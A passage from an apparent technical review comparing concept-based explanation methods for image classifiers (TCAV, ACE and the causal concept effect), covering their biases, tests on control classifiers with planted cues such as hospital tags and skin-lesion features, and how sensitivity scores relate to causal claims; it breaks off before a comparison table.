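ACE also has biases that don't come from a person. *FACE* (2025), which presents a competing method, argues that ACE often introduces artefacts into the concepts, so they may not match how the model makes its decisions. For example, SLIC favours regions of uniform colour, so it may split up a cue made of several colours. The discovery images can also introduce bias. If all 50 zebra photographs came from the same safari, ACE could return a type of vegetation that is rare in other zebra photographs.

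The work each method takes is hard to compare because TCAV's is mostly human labour and ACE's is mostly computing. With the 2019 settings, ACE runs the network on about 7,250 patches per class. If it keeps all 25 clusters and compares each with 40 sets of random images, it also computes 1,000 CAVs, while TCAV would need 40 for a single concept. FastCAV, a faster way of computing CAVs, helps both methods equally. Schmalwasser and colleagues used it in place of the SVM in each and judged it suitable for both. It doesn't reduce the time a person spends naming and checking ACE's clusters.

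Because the methods share a score, they also share its limits, such as missing concepts that matter only in combination.

### What ACE found for basketball, police vans and carousels

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3 and found that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. They inspected 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48 of them. If these images were a random sample, the share among all training images of the class is probably between 87% and 99%. Jerseys are a reliable cue for this class in ImageNet, even though people can play basketball without them.

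The count explains how the network could have learned to use jerseys, but not why they outrank the ball, since Ghorbani and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 images show a ball. The ball's size could be part of the reason. In a wide shot of a game, it may be much smaller than the average segment at the finest level, so a patch that contains it may also contain hands or spectators. A cluster of balls would then come mostly from close-ups. The ranking also compares how many photographs respond to each concept, not how strongly. Stitched images provide some separate support for the jerseys, because jersey patches on a blank background seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball".

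The "Police" lettering was important for "police van", but the asphalt under the van was not. Asphalt is in almost every photograph of the class, so ACE easily formed a cluster from it. Asphalt's low importance is evidence that ACE doesn't simply rank concepts by how common they are. It also fits the argument about closeness, since a patch of road looks much less like a police van than a patch of the van's side does.

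For "carousel", ACE separated the lights, the poles and the seats, and the lights were more important than the seats. A score for the whole object could not show this difference between its parts.

TCAV could have tested all of these concepts, but only if the analyst had thought of them. For basketball, the analyst would have had to suspect the clothing and collect pictures of jerseys from other sports or on hangers, as well as pictures of basketballs. For the police van, the analyst would have needed one folder of "Police" signs on buildings and uniforms and another of empty roads, but few people would test asphalt unless they already suspected the background. For the carousel, the analyst would have had to treat the lights, poles and seats as separate concepts, because a folder of whole carousels would have given a single score for all of them together.

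Once ACE has suggested a cue, the analyst can choose example images for TCAV that are more specific than ACE's clusters. A patch of jersey may include a number, bare arms and bright cloth, and the lettering on a van also shows dark letters on a light surface. ACE gives each mixture a single score. With TCAV, the analyst could compare "Police" signs with signs that carry other words to find out whether the word matters or any large lettering has the same effect.

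### Concepts that ACE can't return

Lions have no stripes, so ACE won't find stripes in photographs of lions. Stripes could still affect the lion logit, most plausibly by lowering it, and TCAV can test this with the same folder of stripe images used for zebras. A TCAV score near 0 would mean that a small step towards stripes raises the lion logit for almost none of the lion photographs. ACE can score only things that appear in the class's images, so it is a poor tool for finding what lowers a class's logit.

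A medical test by Kim and colleagues shows why it can be useful to score a concept that is uncommon in the class. They applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) from retinal photographs. One type of aneurysm is more common at level 2 than at level 1, and doctors treat it as a sign of a more advanced stage, but its TCAV score for level 1 was relatively high. The model also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, which Kim and colleagues regard as consistent with that score. The link is weak, because a feature that raises the level 1 logit doesn't by itself make the model grade an eye as level 2. Still, the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this feature less weight for level 1. ACE might have missed the aneurysms, since its filter removes clusters that come from few images and such small lesions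 could share a segment with healthy tissue.

ACE also has difficulty with location, because it shows and compares patches without their position in the photograph. Nicolson and colleagues could build separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right, but ACE cuts out each patch and enlarges it to fill the input, so it looks the same wherever it came from. Sauter and colleagues therefore left out an experiment in which the correct label depended only on the tissue at the centre of the image. They thought heatmaps would suit it better. Showing the patches in place would help the user, but they note that this requires changing how ACE presents its results.

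ACE can still pick up a property of the whole image, such as overall colour, because it can appear in every patch, but the user may not recognise it. Sauter and colleagues trained a network on two types of skin cancer whose images came from two different collections, without evening out the differences in staining. ACE returned one significant concept, and all its patches came from the same collection. The researchers noticed this by checking the origin of the patches, since it was hard to see from the patches alone.

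Abstract concepts are even harder for ACE. Ghorbani and colleagues note that their method covers only concepts that appear as groups of pixels, and that more complex ones may be difficult to extract automatically. For "apron", ACE might return a cluster of faces, but a high score for faces wouldn't show whether women's faces raise the logit more than men's. TCAV can test this with a folder of images of women and another of men. Kim and colleagues also computed a CAV for "CEO", which no single patch could define, but the vector also responded to pinstripes, so a folder of images may not capture the abstract concept it was chosen to represent.

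### Choosing between the methods

TCAV is the better choice for someone who already suspects a particular cue, such as a hospital's tag on its X-rays. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested TCAV on classifiers they had trained to rely on misleading cues. TCAV detected a text tag and a striped pattern when they supplied these as concepts, but it did poorly on a blurred background even then. When they tested only other concepts, they couldn't tell from the scores that anything was wrong.

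They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median answers for a classifier that relied on a misleading cue. SmoothGrad is a type of saliency map, and the third method shows the training images that most influenced a prediction.

| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
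|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the biased classifier. The difference was modest, because people in the same situation gave a normal classifier a median of just 3. The study didn't include ACE, so it supports using TCAV for a known cue but doesn't show which method is better for an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations of trained models may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare explanation methods on this task.

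An analyst who doesn't suspect a particular cue can reasonably start with ACE, though the evidence for this is limited. When Sauter and colleagues added a small red square to every cancer image in one experiment, ACE returned a cluster that showed the square. But a bright square of a single colour is easy to segment, and in the test by Yeh and colleagues ACE found only about three of the five relevant shapes. A classifier may therefore rely on misleading cues even if none of ACE's clusters look suspicious.

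The two methods can also be combined, with ACE proposing a concept and TCAV testing it on new examples, but most existing combinations don't use new examples. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool, finds concepts with ACE and scores them with TCAV. It uses 10 clusters per class by default instead of 25, which leaves fewer to inspect but makes different concepts more likely to share a cluster. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) also computes TCAV scores for the clusters that ACE finds, in images of plant diseases. In both cases the CAV comes from the discovered patches, so it is as close to the class as before.

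In a stricter procedure for the basketball example, the analyst would first list what the patches in the jersey cluster have in common, including numbers, bare arms and bright cloth. The analyst would then collect a folder of images of each feature from pictures without basketball, and choose comparison images that differ in as little else as possible, such as people in plain T-shirts for jerseys. Finally, the analyst would score each folder on basketball photographs that ACE had not used, because picking the highest of 25 scores favours clusters that scored high partly by chance.

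This procedure is inferred from how the two methods work, and none of the studies above tested it. If the outside jerseys also score high, the effect doesn't depend on patches cut from basketball photographs. If they score low, the network may be responding to something else in the patches, such as the shine of an indoor court, or the new pictures may differ so much from basketball photographs that their CAV misses the feature the network uses. A second folder of jerseys, photographed on players during other indoor sports, would help distinguish these explanations.

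## Tests on classifiers whose reliance is known

Nobody has an independent record of what Inception-V3 relies on when it classifies basketball photographs, so nobody can say whether a high score for jerseys is right. Researchers therefore train control classifiers whose reliance is known, run an explanation method on them, and check whether the result matches what each classifier is known to rely on.

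Researchers can make a control by planting a cue in the images of one class, by training a network to detect a single concept, or by training two networks on the same pictures with different labels. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes BAM, a dataset of objects placed in different scenes. An object concept should score higher for a network trained to name the objects than for one trained to name the scenes, and a scene concept should score higher for the scene network. Both networks are tested with the same concept examples, so a flaw in the examples is less likely to explain a difference between the networks' scores. However, the test covers only the objects and scenes in the dataset.

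Even when a cue is useful during training, a network may ignore it in favour of something else. A good test therefore also measures reliance directly, for instance by adding or removing the cue and recording how the predictions change. With Elements, the dataset of generated shapes, reliance can instead be inferred from accuracy, because a network has to use every concept correctly to classify nearly all the images correctly.

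### Captions that may or may not match the picture

Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their 2018 paper. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each one. They chose a noise level $p$, the fraction of pictures in which a random word replaced the correct caption. With $p = 0$, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab", and with $p = 0.3$, 30% of the pictures had a random word such as "rabbit" instead. They trained four networks, each with a different noise level.

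To find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, Kim et al. measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. Accuracy should stay high if the network relied on the picture and be low if it relied on the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for an "image" concept, made from photographs of the class, and a "caption" concept, made from captioned pictures with all the pixels outside the caption randomly shuffled.

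For cabs, every network had high accuracy without captions and a high TCAV score for the image concept. The networks evidently used the picture even when the caption was always correct, so knowing how a network was trained isn't enough to tell what it relies on. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept both rose with the noise level.

The cucumber result is the stronger evidence, because a vector made from photographs of the class is likely to score high anyway. For cucumbers, the score rose and fell with accuracy across the networks. Still, the test compared only four networks on two classes.

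Accuracy without captions is also only an approximate measure of reliance, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that a photograph of a cab adds 3 to the "cab" logit, the caption "cab" adds 5, and the other logits are zero. Without the caption, "cab" still wins by 3 to 0, so accuracy stays perfect and the network appears to rely on the picture. But if the caption is changed to "cucumber" and adds 5 to that logit instead, "cucumber" wins by 5 to 3. Testing the networks on pictures with wrong captions would have revealed this reliance on the caption.

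### What people learned from saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could judge from saliency maps which concept mattered more to these networks. They recruited 50 people online and used the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each person worked on one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two types of saliency map. In each task, the person looked at four images with their saliency maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were, from 1 to 10.

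People were right 52% of the time overall. In more than half of the conditions, they rated the wrong concept as more important or saw no significant difference. For the cab network with perfect captions, they thought the caption mattered more. They saw no difference for the network with 100% noise, although its captions were useless during training. People were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

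These participants saw saliency maps but no TCAV scores, so the experiment compares their reading of the maps with the researchers' own reading of the scores. A person who saw a score of 0.9 for the picture and 0.3 for the caption would probably say that the classifier relied more on the picture, but the experiment didn't test how many people would say this or whether they would understand what the score measures.

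Adebayo and colleagues later did show TCAV results to people, in the study of dog-breed classifiers where only those who also knew about possible cues rejected the biased one. This result calls for caution because a one-point difference in median ratings can arise without any explanation. Among people who knew about the cues but saw no explanation, the median was 3 for the normal classifier and 4 for the biased one. With TCAV, the medians also differed by one point, but the normal classifier was rated higher.

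### Planted cues that the user knows about

For their tests without human participants, Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one class. In hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to every image of a child before puberty and trained networks to sort the X-rays into five age groups. They planted the same cues in knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

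They checked each network's reliance with a spurious score. For a cue that they had planted in class $j$, this is

$$P(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the cue} \mid \text{prediction is not } j \text{ without it})$$

If a network assigns 200 X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag changes 180 of these predictions to "pre-puberty", its spurious score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as biased if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class. The score is a more direct measure than accuracy on images without the cue, because it shows whether the cue can change a prediction.

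When given each cue as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur, even though the spurious score had confirmed that the networks used it. An unremarkable TCAV score therefore doesn't rule out that a network uses a suspected cue, particularly one spread over the image.

Adebayo and colleagues also looked for false alarms and found that saliency maps often highlighted the tag even in networks that ignored it. They conclude that TCAV was less prone to this error because its scores didn't indicate that the normal networks relied on the planted cues.

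*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) varied the strength of a cue rather than only adding or omitting it. The researchers pasted the letter U or Z into photographs of cars and planes and trained three networks, each with a different correlation between letter and class. Their method, U-ACE, and the methods they compared it with all gave "U" less importance for the class "car" as the correlation fell. Despite its name, U-ACE isn't a version of ACE, and it scores concepts that the user supplies.

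### Planted cues that nobody tests

An analyst who didn't know about the tag would have tested other concepts. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this for the hand X-rays with six clinical concepts, drawn from the finger joints, bones and wrist that a radiologist would inspect to judge a child's age. They compared the scores from normal and biased networks with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. They found no significant difference for any of the three cues, so the analyst would not have noticed the bias from the scores.

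A network that relies on a tag may well respond less to bones, but its TCAV scores for bone features can stay the same because TCAV counts only the signs of the slopes. Suppose the logit for "pre-puberty" is three times the strength of some wrist feature in a normal network, and 0.3 times that strength plus a large contribution from the tag in a biased one. The wrist feature has a TCAV score of 1 in both. A score based on the size of the slope would be a tenth as large in the biased network, but an analyst would need a normal network for comparison to notice the difference.

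A large library of concepts is a partial solution, because the user doesn't have to suspect the right cue if the library contains it. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) uses concept vectors to explain a network's mistakes. The researchers planted a link between a class and a concept in 20 training scenarios, such as dogs with snow or cats with cabinets, and checked how often their method ranked the planted concept in its top three. It did so 98% of the time for dogs with chairs and every time for dogs with snow. In the control condition, the figure was 0% for both, but 66% for birds with water, so some concepts may rank high without a planted link.

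Automatic searches for unknown cues also have problems. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, which clusters a network's saliency maps to reveal different ways of reaching a prediction. It had trouble with complex features and with data in which very few images lacked the usual link between the cue and the class. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* is more optimistic about unknown cues, but notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods.

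### Controls for clinical concepts

Tags and stripes are easy to add to images, but a doctor wants to know whether a method can detect reliance on natural features, which often occur together. Rahman and colleagues tested this with networks trained on photographs of skin lesions. They used the seven features of a clinical checklist for melanoma, including pigmentation, vascular structures (visible blood vessels) and a blue-whitish veil. A labelling network trained on expert labels scored each photograph between 0 and 1 on each feature.

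Their first controls were networks trained to separate the quarter of the photographs with the highest values for a feature from the quarter with the lowest. This failed for the veil because only 41 of 33,126 photographs had a value of 0.5 or more, so even the top quarter mostly had values near zero. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and, in the opposite direction, by 1.12 in pigment network (a grid-like pattern of colour). A network could therefore tell the groups apart from the other features.

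TCAV nevertheless passed the test for this control, because "veil" scored highest in six of eight settings. Rahman and colleagues point out that this success is circular. The concept examples for "veil" came from the same labels as the control's training images, so both contained the same mixture of features. TCAV could match the control to the "veil" folder even if neither had much to do with veils.

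They therefore built matched controls for four features: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures, which are areas where a lesion has partly faded. For a given feature, they paired each photograph that had a high value with one that had a low value, similar values for the other six features and the same diagnosis, melanoma or benign. To measure similarity, they rescaled the other six features to a standard deviation of 1 and computed the straight-line distance between the photographs. They usually allowed a distance of at most 0.5. For example, two photographs that differed by 0.3 in one feature, by 0.4 in another and not at all in the rest would be exactly at the limit, since $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.

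The resulting groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target feature and by no more than 0.158 in any other. The researchers trained 16 controls, four for each of the four features: three ResNet-50 networks from different random seeds and one vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

TCAV was compared with a counterfactual audit, which uses a generator that makes artificial lesion photographs with chosen values for the seven features. The audit raises one feature from 0 to 1, keeps the generator's other inputs fixed, and measures how the control classifier's logit changes. All 16 controls passed the audit, which required the target feature to have the largest positive and significant effect for at least three of four starting points.

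TCAV passed for a control if, in at least six of eight settings, the target had the highest average score of the seven features and differed significantly from random CAVs. The settings combined two layers, two sets of concept examples and two groups of photographs to score. TCAV passed for 11 of the 16 controls. Picking a feature at random would pass for about two, even if all eight settings always agreed, so TCAV clearly did better than chance.

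TCAV recovered the target in 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls but in none of the four vision transformers. One possible reason is that Rahman and colleagues averaged activations over all positions, whereas a vision transformer usually computes its logits from a single special position after the last block. Failing at one of the two layers means failing in four settings, which is enough to fail the test. On convolutional networks, which Kim and colleagues and Ghorbani and colleagues studied, TCAV was nearly as successful as the audit.

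Rahman and colleagues ran TCAV with Captum's default settings on three matched controls, and it recovered none of them. It used only the last of the two layers, where almost all its scores were exactly 0 or 1. Three controls are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result is a reason to check the layer before relying on the defaults. They also found that Captum 0.9.0 reported an accuracy of 0.5 for a CAV that separated two groups perfectly. The error did not affect the vectors, but it would mislead anyone who used accuracy to check them.

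A much simpler method also found the target in all 16 controls. It uses regression to predict the control's logit on real photographs from the feature values and the average colour. However, matching makes this task easier than usual by removing much of the correlation between features. In ordinary training data, a regression may attribute one feature's effect to another that occurs with it.

### A classifier with nothing to find

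A control can also show whether a method reports strong effects where there shouldn't be any. Rahman and colleagues trained a network on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so the photographs contained no information about the labels. They divided the largest effect of any feature on this network by the median of the largest effects on the real melanoma classifiers. They had decided in advance that this ratio should stay below 0.25. For TCAV, the effect was the difference between a feature's average score and that of random CAVs.

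They also checked whether each method gave similar results for melanoma classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They measured the similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the effects have the same order for two classifiers and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows these results and those for the matched controls.

| Method | Matched controls recovered | Shuffled-label ratio | Ratio adjusted for the spread of the logits | Agreement between seeds |
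|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 0.023 | 0.47 | 0.883 |
| TCAV, researchers' version | 11 of 16 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.318 |
| TCAV, Captum defaults | 0 of 3 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.209 |
| Regression on real photographs | 16 of 16 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.976 |

TCAV's strongest effect on the network with shuffled labels was nearly as large as on a typical melanoma classifier (a ratio of 0.834). TCAV ignores the size of each slope, so even a weak response to pigmentation can produce an effect that large.

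The comparison with the other methods is less clear than it appears from the unadjusted ratios. The shuffled-label network's logits had a standard deviation of only 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers, so any effect measured in logits was bound to be small. After the researchers divided the effects by these standard deviations, the ratios for the audit and the regression also exceeded 0.25. They concluded that one such network wasn't enough to distinguish the methods and trained 17 more. The audit's rule for matched controls, which depends only on which feature has the largest effect, would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation controls and one as a pigment-network control. They didn't run TCAV on the additional networks, so its rate of false passes is unknown.

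This seems to conflict with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that TCAV rarely gives false alarms. But they tested tags and stripes on well-trained networks for which these cues were not useful. Pigmentation is visible in most lesions and can affect even a network with nothing useful to learn. A low rate of false alarms for artificial cues may therefore not carry over to natural concepts.

The low agreement between seeds may mean that the networks learned different things, or that TCAV gives unstable results for networks that behave alike. The second explanation seems more likely because the other two methods produced similar profiles for the same networks. But stable results aren't necessarily accurate. The regression was the most stable method, yet its results differed from the audit's on which features mattered to the melanoma classifiers.

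Rahman and colleagues state several limits to their comparison. Their version of TCAV averages activations over positions, so other versions and layers might do better, and they suggest that PatternCAV might behave differently. They wrote the rules for the matched controls after the first design failed but before running the tests. The generator isn't precise, since raising pigmentation also changed other features. Each control's training target is known, but its mechanism isn't, so it may detect the target through something that no label measured.

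Another weakness is that the same labelling network supplied the values for the controls, the generator and some of TCAV's concept examples. The researchers therefore built 12 more controls for three of the four features, using labels from a second network. They found too few matching pairs for regression structures. The audit recovered all 12 targets, but the researchers didn't test TCAV on these controls.

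### The few tests of ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues validated ACE with human judgements and by adding and removing concepts. Neither method can show whether ACE recovers a cue that the classifier is known to rely on. Later papers have mostly used the same kinds of test. *FACE*, for example, compares its method with ACE on a ResNet-34 by inserting and deleting concepts, and reports that ACE did substantially worse than methods based on matrix factorisation. Tests of ACE on control classifiers are rare, and each covers only part of the method or a narrow range of cues.

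Sauter and colleagues made the most complete attempt, in experiments with skin tissue that included the red square ACE found. The network with the red square classified every test image correctly, and ACE returned four significant concepts for cancer, one of which clearly showed the square. A user would have recognised that concept as suspicious, but could not have singled it out from the scores alone.

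The other biases that Sauter and colleagues planted were harder to identify. In one experiment, they trained a network without images with a common type of healthy skin tissue. ACE returned one significant concept for cancer and five for healthy tissue, compared with four and one for an unbiased network. They took this as a sign of a fault, because pathologists diagnose cancer by the presence of cancerous features. But the scores looked similar when they instead reduced the share of cancer images, so a user couldn't have told from the scores which bias was present.

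These experiments also give direct evidence that the grey around ACE's patches can distort its results. At first, the networks treated the outlines of the segments as a feature of cancer, the concepts looked random or meaningless, and some TCAV scores favoured the wrong class. The problems disappeared after Sauter and colleagues covered random parts of the training images with grey, so that the networks learned to ignore it. ACE therefore succeeded on networks that the researchers had prepared for it, but someone who has to explain a finished classifier can't prepare it this way. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by trial and error and judged the concepts by eye, knowing which bias they had planted.

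Adebayo and colleagues tested only ACE's first step, segmentation, on images with the planted cues. The hospital tag formed a separate segment in just 25% of the examples, and segmentation didn't work for the stripes or the blur. ACE's 2019 settings use 50 discovery images, and 25% of those is 12 or 13. If the tag formed one segment at each of the three sizes, 13 images would supply 39 segments, too few to meet any of the filter's three conditions. ACE could still keep a cluster that included other segments with parts of the tag, so it wouldn't necessarily miss the cue.

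In the test by Yeh and colleagues, people recovered about three of the five relevant shapes from ACE's concepts. Five shapes chosen at random from the 15 would include 1.7 relevant ones on average, so ACE did better than chance.

### What a full test of ACE would need

A fuller test could start with pairs of networks trained on images containing the same tag. The tag would appear in only one class for the biased network and equally often in every class for the normal network. Spurious scores would confirm that only the biased network relied on it. Both networks should then receive the same discovery images containing tags. ACE might return a cluster of tags for both, because the clustering step finds what the images have in common, but the tag should score high only for the biased network. Without the normal network, we can't tell whether ACE has detected reliance or just a conspicuous object.

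The cues should vary in size, colour, location and frequency. A red square in every image is about the easiest case for SLIC and ACE's filter. Harder cases include a tag with several colours, a mark smaller than the finest segments, a blurred background, and a cue that appears in only 10% of the class's images. Natural concepts would need matched controls like those for skin lesions, since a cluster of patches can contain several features that occur together.

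Researchers should also record the result of each step, including how often the cue forms its own segment, what share of its cluster shows it, whether the cluster passes the filter, and where its score ranks. If the cue rarely forms its own segment, the segmentation needs to be improved. A low score for a clean cluster suggests a problem with the CAV or the TCAV score. Repeating the test with grey-padded comparison images would show how much of the score comes from the padding.

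The number of different cues matters more than the number of networks. Four networks trained on the same pairs of photographs are correlated replicates. Rahman and colleagues say this of their own controls and count each feature as one unit of evidence. If ACE found 10 of 20 independently chosen cues, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

The people who inspect ACE's clusters shouldn't know which cue the researchers planted, or whether they planted one. They would see ACE's output for a mix of biased and normal networks, name anything suspicious, and decide whether they would use each classifier. Comparing their answers with those of people who saw only the predictions would show how often ACE helps someone find an unknown cue, and how often it leads them to reject a sound classifier.

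## From a score to a claim about the model's reasoning

An analyst who explains a finished classifier has only a score, such as 0.9 for "striped" and the class "zebra", and no control to check it against. Concluding from this score that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras requires four assumptions: that the CAV represents stripes, that a tiny step along it represents the presence of stripes, that a rising logit in most photographs means stripes are important, and that the effect comes from stripes and not from something that usually appears with them.

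The checks on the vector, such as comparing it with the vectors of related concepts, test only whether it represents stripes. The other three assumptions need different kinds of evidence, and the amount needed depends on what the analyst wants to claim.

### Encoded, sensitive and causal

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish between encoding a concept and using it, but "using" can mean either that the output responds to a small step along the CAV or that changing the concept in the image changes the prediction. Encoding and these two kinds of use are three different claims, each with its own measurement.

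| Claim | Example | Measurement that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer encodes the concept | A linear classifier can read "striped" from a layer of a ResNet-50 | The classifier's accuracy on unseen images |
| The output is sensitive to the concept's vector | A small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit in most zebra photographs | The TCAV score, compared with scores for random folders |
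| The concept has a causal effect on the prediction | Removing the glasses from a portrait lowers the probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40 | The change in output between two images that differ only in the concept |

The portrait comes from Goyal, Feder and colleagues' *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). They trained the classifier on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For a classifier trained on a 60–40 split, removing the glasses from another portrait lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

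None of these claims guarantees another. A layer can encode a concept that has no effect on a given class. A step along a CAV can change a logit even if no change to the concept itself would produce that step, as in the brightness example. And a concept can affect the prediction even if a linear classifier can't detect it in the chosen layer, because the layer may represent it in a more complicated way.

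Some researchers make a large change to the activations instead of a tiny one. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a photograph that a network classified as "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing a concept from some positions in a layer's activations didn't change the predicted class. Adding a different concept there changed it to "runway" with 57% confidence in one case, and to "apartment building" with 22% in another. This is stronger evidence than a slope because the prediction changed. But this method alters the network's internal activations directly, and perhaps no photograph would produce the altered ones. In the second case they probably didn't resemble any class closely, since the confidence was only 22%.

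### From a positive slope to importance

A slope describes the logit close to one photograph's activation, whereas the presence of a concept is usually a large change. Suppose that moving a distance $t$ along the CAV changes the logit by

$$2t - t^2$$

The slope at $t = 0$ is 2, so TCAV counts the photograph as positive, and a step of 0.1 raises the logit by 0.19. But if adding the full concept corresponds to $t = 3$, the logit falls by 3. An analyst can check for this by taking steps of several sizes, all small enough to keep the activations within the range that the network normally produces. Nicolson and colleagues scaled down the CAVs for this reason in their own tests.

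A rising logit also doesn't always make the class more likely. The classifier turns all its logits into probabilities together, so what matters is how fast one logit rises compared with the others. If $s_j$ is the sensitivity of class $j$'s logit and $p_j$ is that class's probability, differentiating the formula for the probabilities gives the rate at which the probability of class $k$ changes:

$$p_k\Big(s_k - \sum_j p_j s_j\Big)$$

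The sum is the average of the classes' sensitivities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a photograph has a probability of 0.6 for "zebra" and 0.4 for "tiger", and a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit at a rate of 1 and the tiger logit at a rate of 2. The average is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$, so the probability of "zebra" changes at a rate of $0.6 \times (1 - 1.4) = -0.24$. If every photograph were like this one, stripes would get a TCAV score of 1 for "zebra", even though a step towards stripes would lower the probability of "zebra".

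An analyst who wants to say that a concept pushes the model towards "zebra" over "tiger" should compute the TCAV score on the difference between the zebra and tiger logits. This is easy to do, since the program already computes the gradient of one logit and can do the same for the other.

### Two concepts that occur together

Even a large and consistent effect may be due to another concept. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises bicycles without relying on cars, although the two often appear together in its training set, with a correlation of 0.8. Removing the cars from the photographs would barely change the classifier's output for "bicycle", but an explanation method might still report that cars matter.

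To see how TCAV could do this, suppose that cars and bicycles each appear in half of the photographs. A correlation of 0.8 then means that 90% of the photographs with a car also contain a bicycle, compared with 10% of those without a car. Let a layer have one activation for bicycles and one for cars, each equal to 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. If the "car" folder and the comparison images come from this collection, their mean activations are $(0.9, 1)$ and $(0.1, 0)$, and the difference of means is

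$$v_{\text{car}} = (0.9, 1) - (0.1, 0) = (0.8, 1)$$

The bicycle logit depends only on the bicycle activation, so its gradient is $(1, 0)$ for every photograph. Its sensitivity along the unit vector is $0.8/1.28 \approx 0.62$, which is positive, so "car" gets a TCAV score of 1. But adding a car to a photograph moves the activation along $(0, 1)$, which doesn't change the bicycle logit.

A linear classifier would avoid the error in this simple example because the car activation alone separates the two groups. Real activations are noisier. If the car activation also varied randomly within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5, Fisher's discriminant would give the bicycle activation a weight of $0.8/0.09 \approx 8.9$ and the car activation a weight of $1/0.25 = 4$. The "car" vector would then point mostly towards bicycles, because the bicycle activation would be the more reliable sign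 that a photograph contains a car.

Balancing the examples solves the problem here. If half of the photographs in each group contain a bicycle, the difference of means is $(0, 1)$ and the sensitivity is 0. But if the network has a single activation that responds to both cars and bicycles, no choice of examples can separate them at that layer. ACE's patches offer some protection against objects elsewhere in the photograph, since a patch cut from a car door seldom includes a bicycle, but not against properties in the same patch, such as a jersey and the bare arms next to it.

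Goyal and colleagues trained a network to decide whether the coloured bar in a picture was horizontal or vertical. In the pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network's prediction stayed the same when the researchers repainted a bar, which showed that it had learned to ignore colour. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

They suspect that the correlation between colour and class misled TCAV, which fits the car example. Alternatively, colour may have a real but negligible effect. They measured how repainting changed the network's output, which for two classes is a probability, while TCAV uses the logit. If repainting a bar lowered its logit from 10 to 9, the probability would fall only from 0.99995 to 0.99988, and a score of 1 would correctly describe the slopes. Comparing the logits before and after repainting would show which explanation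 is right. In either case, it would be wrong to report that the network uses colour to classify the bars.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues, who include Been Kim, propose to measure the effect of the concept directly. For a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), an image $I$ and a classifier's output $f(I)$, the causal concept effect (CaCE) is

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

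The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over images. The notation $do(C = 1)$, from causal inference, means putting the concept into the image and leaving everything else unchanged. The subscript $g$ specifies the process that makes the images, which matters because pasting a car into a photograph may have a different effect from photographing a street with a car in it.

Without the *do*, the formula would compare images that happen to have the concept with images that lack it. Suppose 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars are red, the rest are green, the two classes are equally common, and a network ignores colour and is always right. The average probability of "horizontal" is then 0.6 for red bars and 0.4 for green ones, a difference of 0.2. Repainting a bar doesn't change the network's output, so the causal effect is 0. Goyal and colleagues measured a difference of 0.21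 and a causal effect of 0.00 in this situation.

For real photographs, the pairs of images come from a trained generator, because nobody can change the concept in the scene itself. The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list, together with labels for the class and the concept, back into an image. One estimate uses only the decoder. It draws a random list, generates one image with the concept and one without, and compares the classifier's outputs. The other estimate encodes a real image, switches its concept label, decodes it, and compares the classifier's outputs for the new image and the original. This method also works for a single image, as in the portraits with glasses.

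The table compares these estimates with the true effect for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in. In both cases the researchers could change the concept. The percentages show how often the concept, a red bar or the pasted object, appeared in each class during training.

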